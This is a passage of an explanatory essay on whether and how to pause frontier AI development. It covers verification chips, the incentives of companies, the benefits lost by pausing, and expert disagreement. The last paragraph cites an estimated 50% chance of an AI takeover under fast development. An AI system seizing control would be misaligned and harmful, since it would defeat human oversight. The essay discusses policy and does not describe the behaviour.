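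Dual use is a harder problem to solve, and it is why Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone". Chips that can only run approved models would separate everyday use from dangerous training by design. Negotiators between the wars had no equivalent for aircraft factories. Until those chips replaced the existing ones, governments would depend on tools for detecting forbidden training, which Fithian concedes are still under development. Barnett warns that states may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

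Unlike the first nuclear weapons, frontier AI belongs to private companies, which have a great deal to lose. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel shares fell by between 3% and 6% on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Early profits also gave CFC makers a reason to oppose the Montreal Protocol, but they could sell substitutes afterwards. AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, which would reduce their losses. There are also few of them, and the Fable order shows that a government can overrule one within days. A domestic law that bound all of them would remove their fear of each other, but not of foreign companies. Eichengreen and his coauthors acknowledge that a freeze could also turn today's leaders into protected monopolists unless somebody regulated their prices.

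Restraint would also deprive people of AI's benefits. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. They take the danger seriously, but in a sequel, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They worry in particular that governments would regulate badly, for instance by banning data centres wholesale. They would rather prepare now, by improving verification and talking to China, and slow the riskiest research only if it passes an agreed threshold.

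Rodriguez replies that people have barely begun to use the models they already have. That is a good defence of a pause of a year or two, but a less convincing one of a ten-year freeze, during which some people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. Suppose a pause would forgo 5 units of benefit and a catastrophe would destroy 1,000. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. If nobody makes AI safer during the pause, it would only delay the danger along with the benefits, without lowering that chance.

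People who know the technology well disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, calls the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). With the payoffs in Katja Grace's game, a government that believed Christiano would hold back if its rival did, while one that believed Huang would build regardless. Inspections would be enough to reassure the first government that its rival was holding back, but the second would still build.
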